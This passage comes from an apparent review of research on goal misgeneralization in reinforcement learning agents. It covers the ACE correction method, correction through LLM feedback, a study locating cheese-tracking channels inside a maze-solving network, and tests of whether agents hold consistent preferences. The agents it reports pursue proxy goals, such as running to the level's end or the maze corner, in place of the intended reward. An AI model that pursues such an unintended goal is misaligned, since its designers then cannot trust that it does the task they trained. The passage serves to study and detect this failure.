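Armstrong and colleagues call the best result a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beat a random mover by 16.20 percentage points, compared with 3.63 for the standard agent. The standard agent got 59% of coins and ACE got 72%. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent would do if it trained on moved-coin levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of the coins ACE missed were due to the method itself. In one level they show, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

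The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't check how it arrived at its two hypotheses. ACE also needs images from the changed levels to correct anything. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no such images, and neither would any system whose designers didn't know that the world had changed. The result does show that very little additional information can settle which hypothesis is right once someone knows to ask.

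*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes pausing training, having a large language model assess recordings of the agent's play, and continuing training with a reward model built from those assessments. This requires the language model to detect from the recordings that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Does the agent have a goal?

Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as solving some other task well, not that the agent has desires or an inner representation of a goal. This addresses a possible objection that "goal" is too grand a word for an agent that presses right and jumps when something is in the way, since a fixed rule could do much the same and the program that moved right at random collected nearly as many coins.

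Their definition is also stricter in requiring the model to be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to perform well. ACE offers some evidence of this for CoinRun. The agent collected far more coins after 100,000 additional steps, equal to only 0.05% of the original training, so it probably already had most of the necessary skill.

Maze is better evidence than CoinRun that the agent is pursuing a goal. The walls are different in every maze, so an agent that reliably reaches the upper right corner has to find a new route each time. An agent that always favoured moving up and right would often get stuck in a dead end.

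It is hard to say exactly which goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall wall instead of the end of the level, which is why the test with a permeable wall was useful. Langosco and colleagues say that a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes and that other descriptions may fit. For Keys and Chests, a commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" in place of their "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, agreed in the same discussion that the CoinRun agent is best described as heading for the end of the level. He was less sure of the post's attempt to look inside the network, which used images from the Procgen version of CoinRun to study an agent trained on the 2018 version. The Procgen version leaves out the speed display.

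A more serious complication is that an agent may have several goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' Maze agents, trained with the cheese inside a 5 × 5 area in the upper right corner. They collected 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearer.

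Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer of the network responded to the cheese's position. When they raised a single value in one of these channels, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. When they replaced the values in all 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

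Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals depending on the situation, so it is too simple to say that it just seeks the corner. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent differs in that its features seemed to leave out the coin. Training may explain the difference, because a mouse that has to find cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 area needs to see it, while a CoinRun agent can earn every reward by running right.

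Agents with several goals could still have consistent preferences. Brown and Young tested for this by giving every object a score and checking whether the scores predict which of two objects an agent will reach first:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\left(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)\right)$$

The function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of one half and a difference of 1 into about 73%. No set of scores could fit an agent whose choices were circular, such as preferring a red ring to a blue cross, the blue cross to a black plus, and the black plus to the red ring. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required consistent choices between these objects. This favours the goal interpretation, at least for agents in simple mazes.

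They also trained most agents on one goal and then on another. The agents often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent's goal therefore depends on the order of its training as well as on the final reward.

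None of this shows how often goal misgeneralization happens when nobody sets out to cause it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. They propose taking features that stay fixed during training, varying each one at test time, and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. C-Procgen's adjustable settings would suit such a study.
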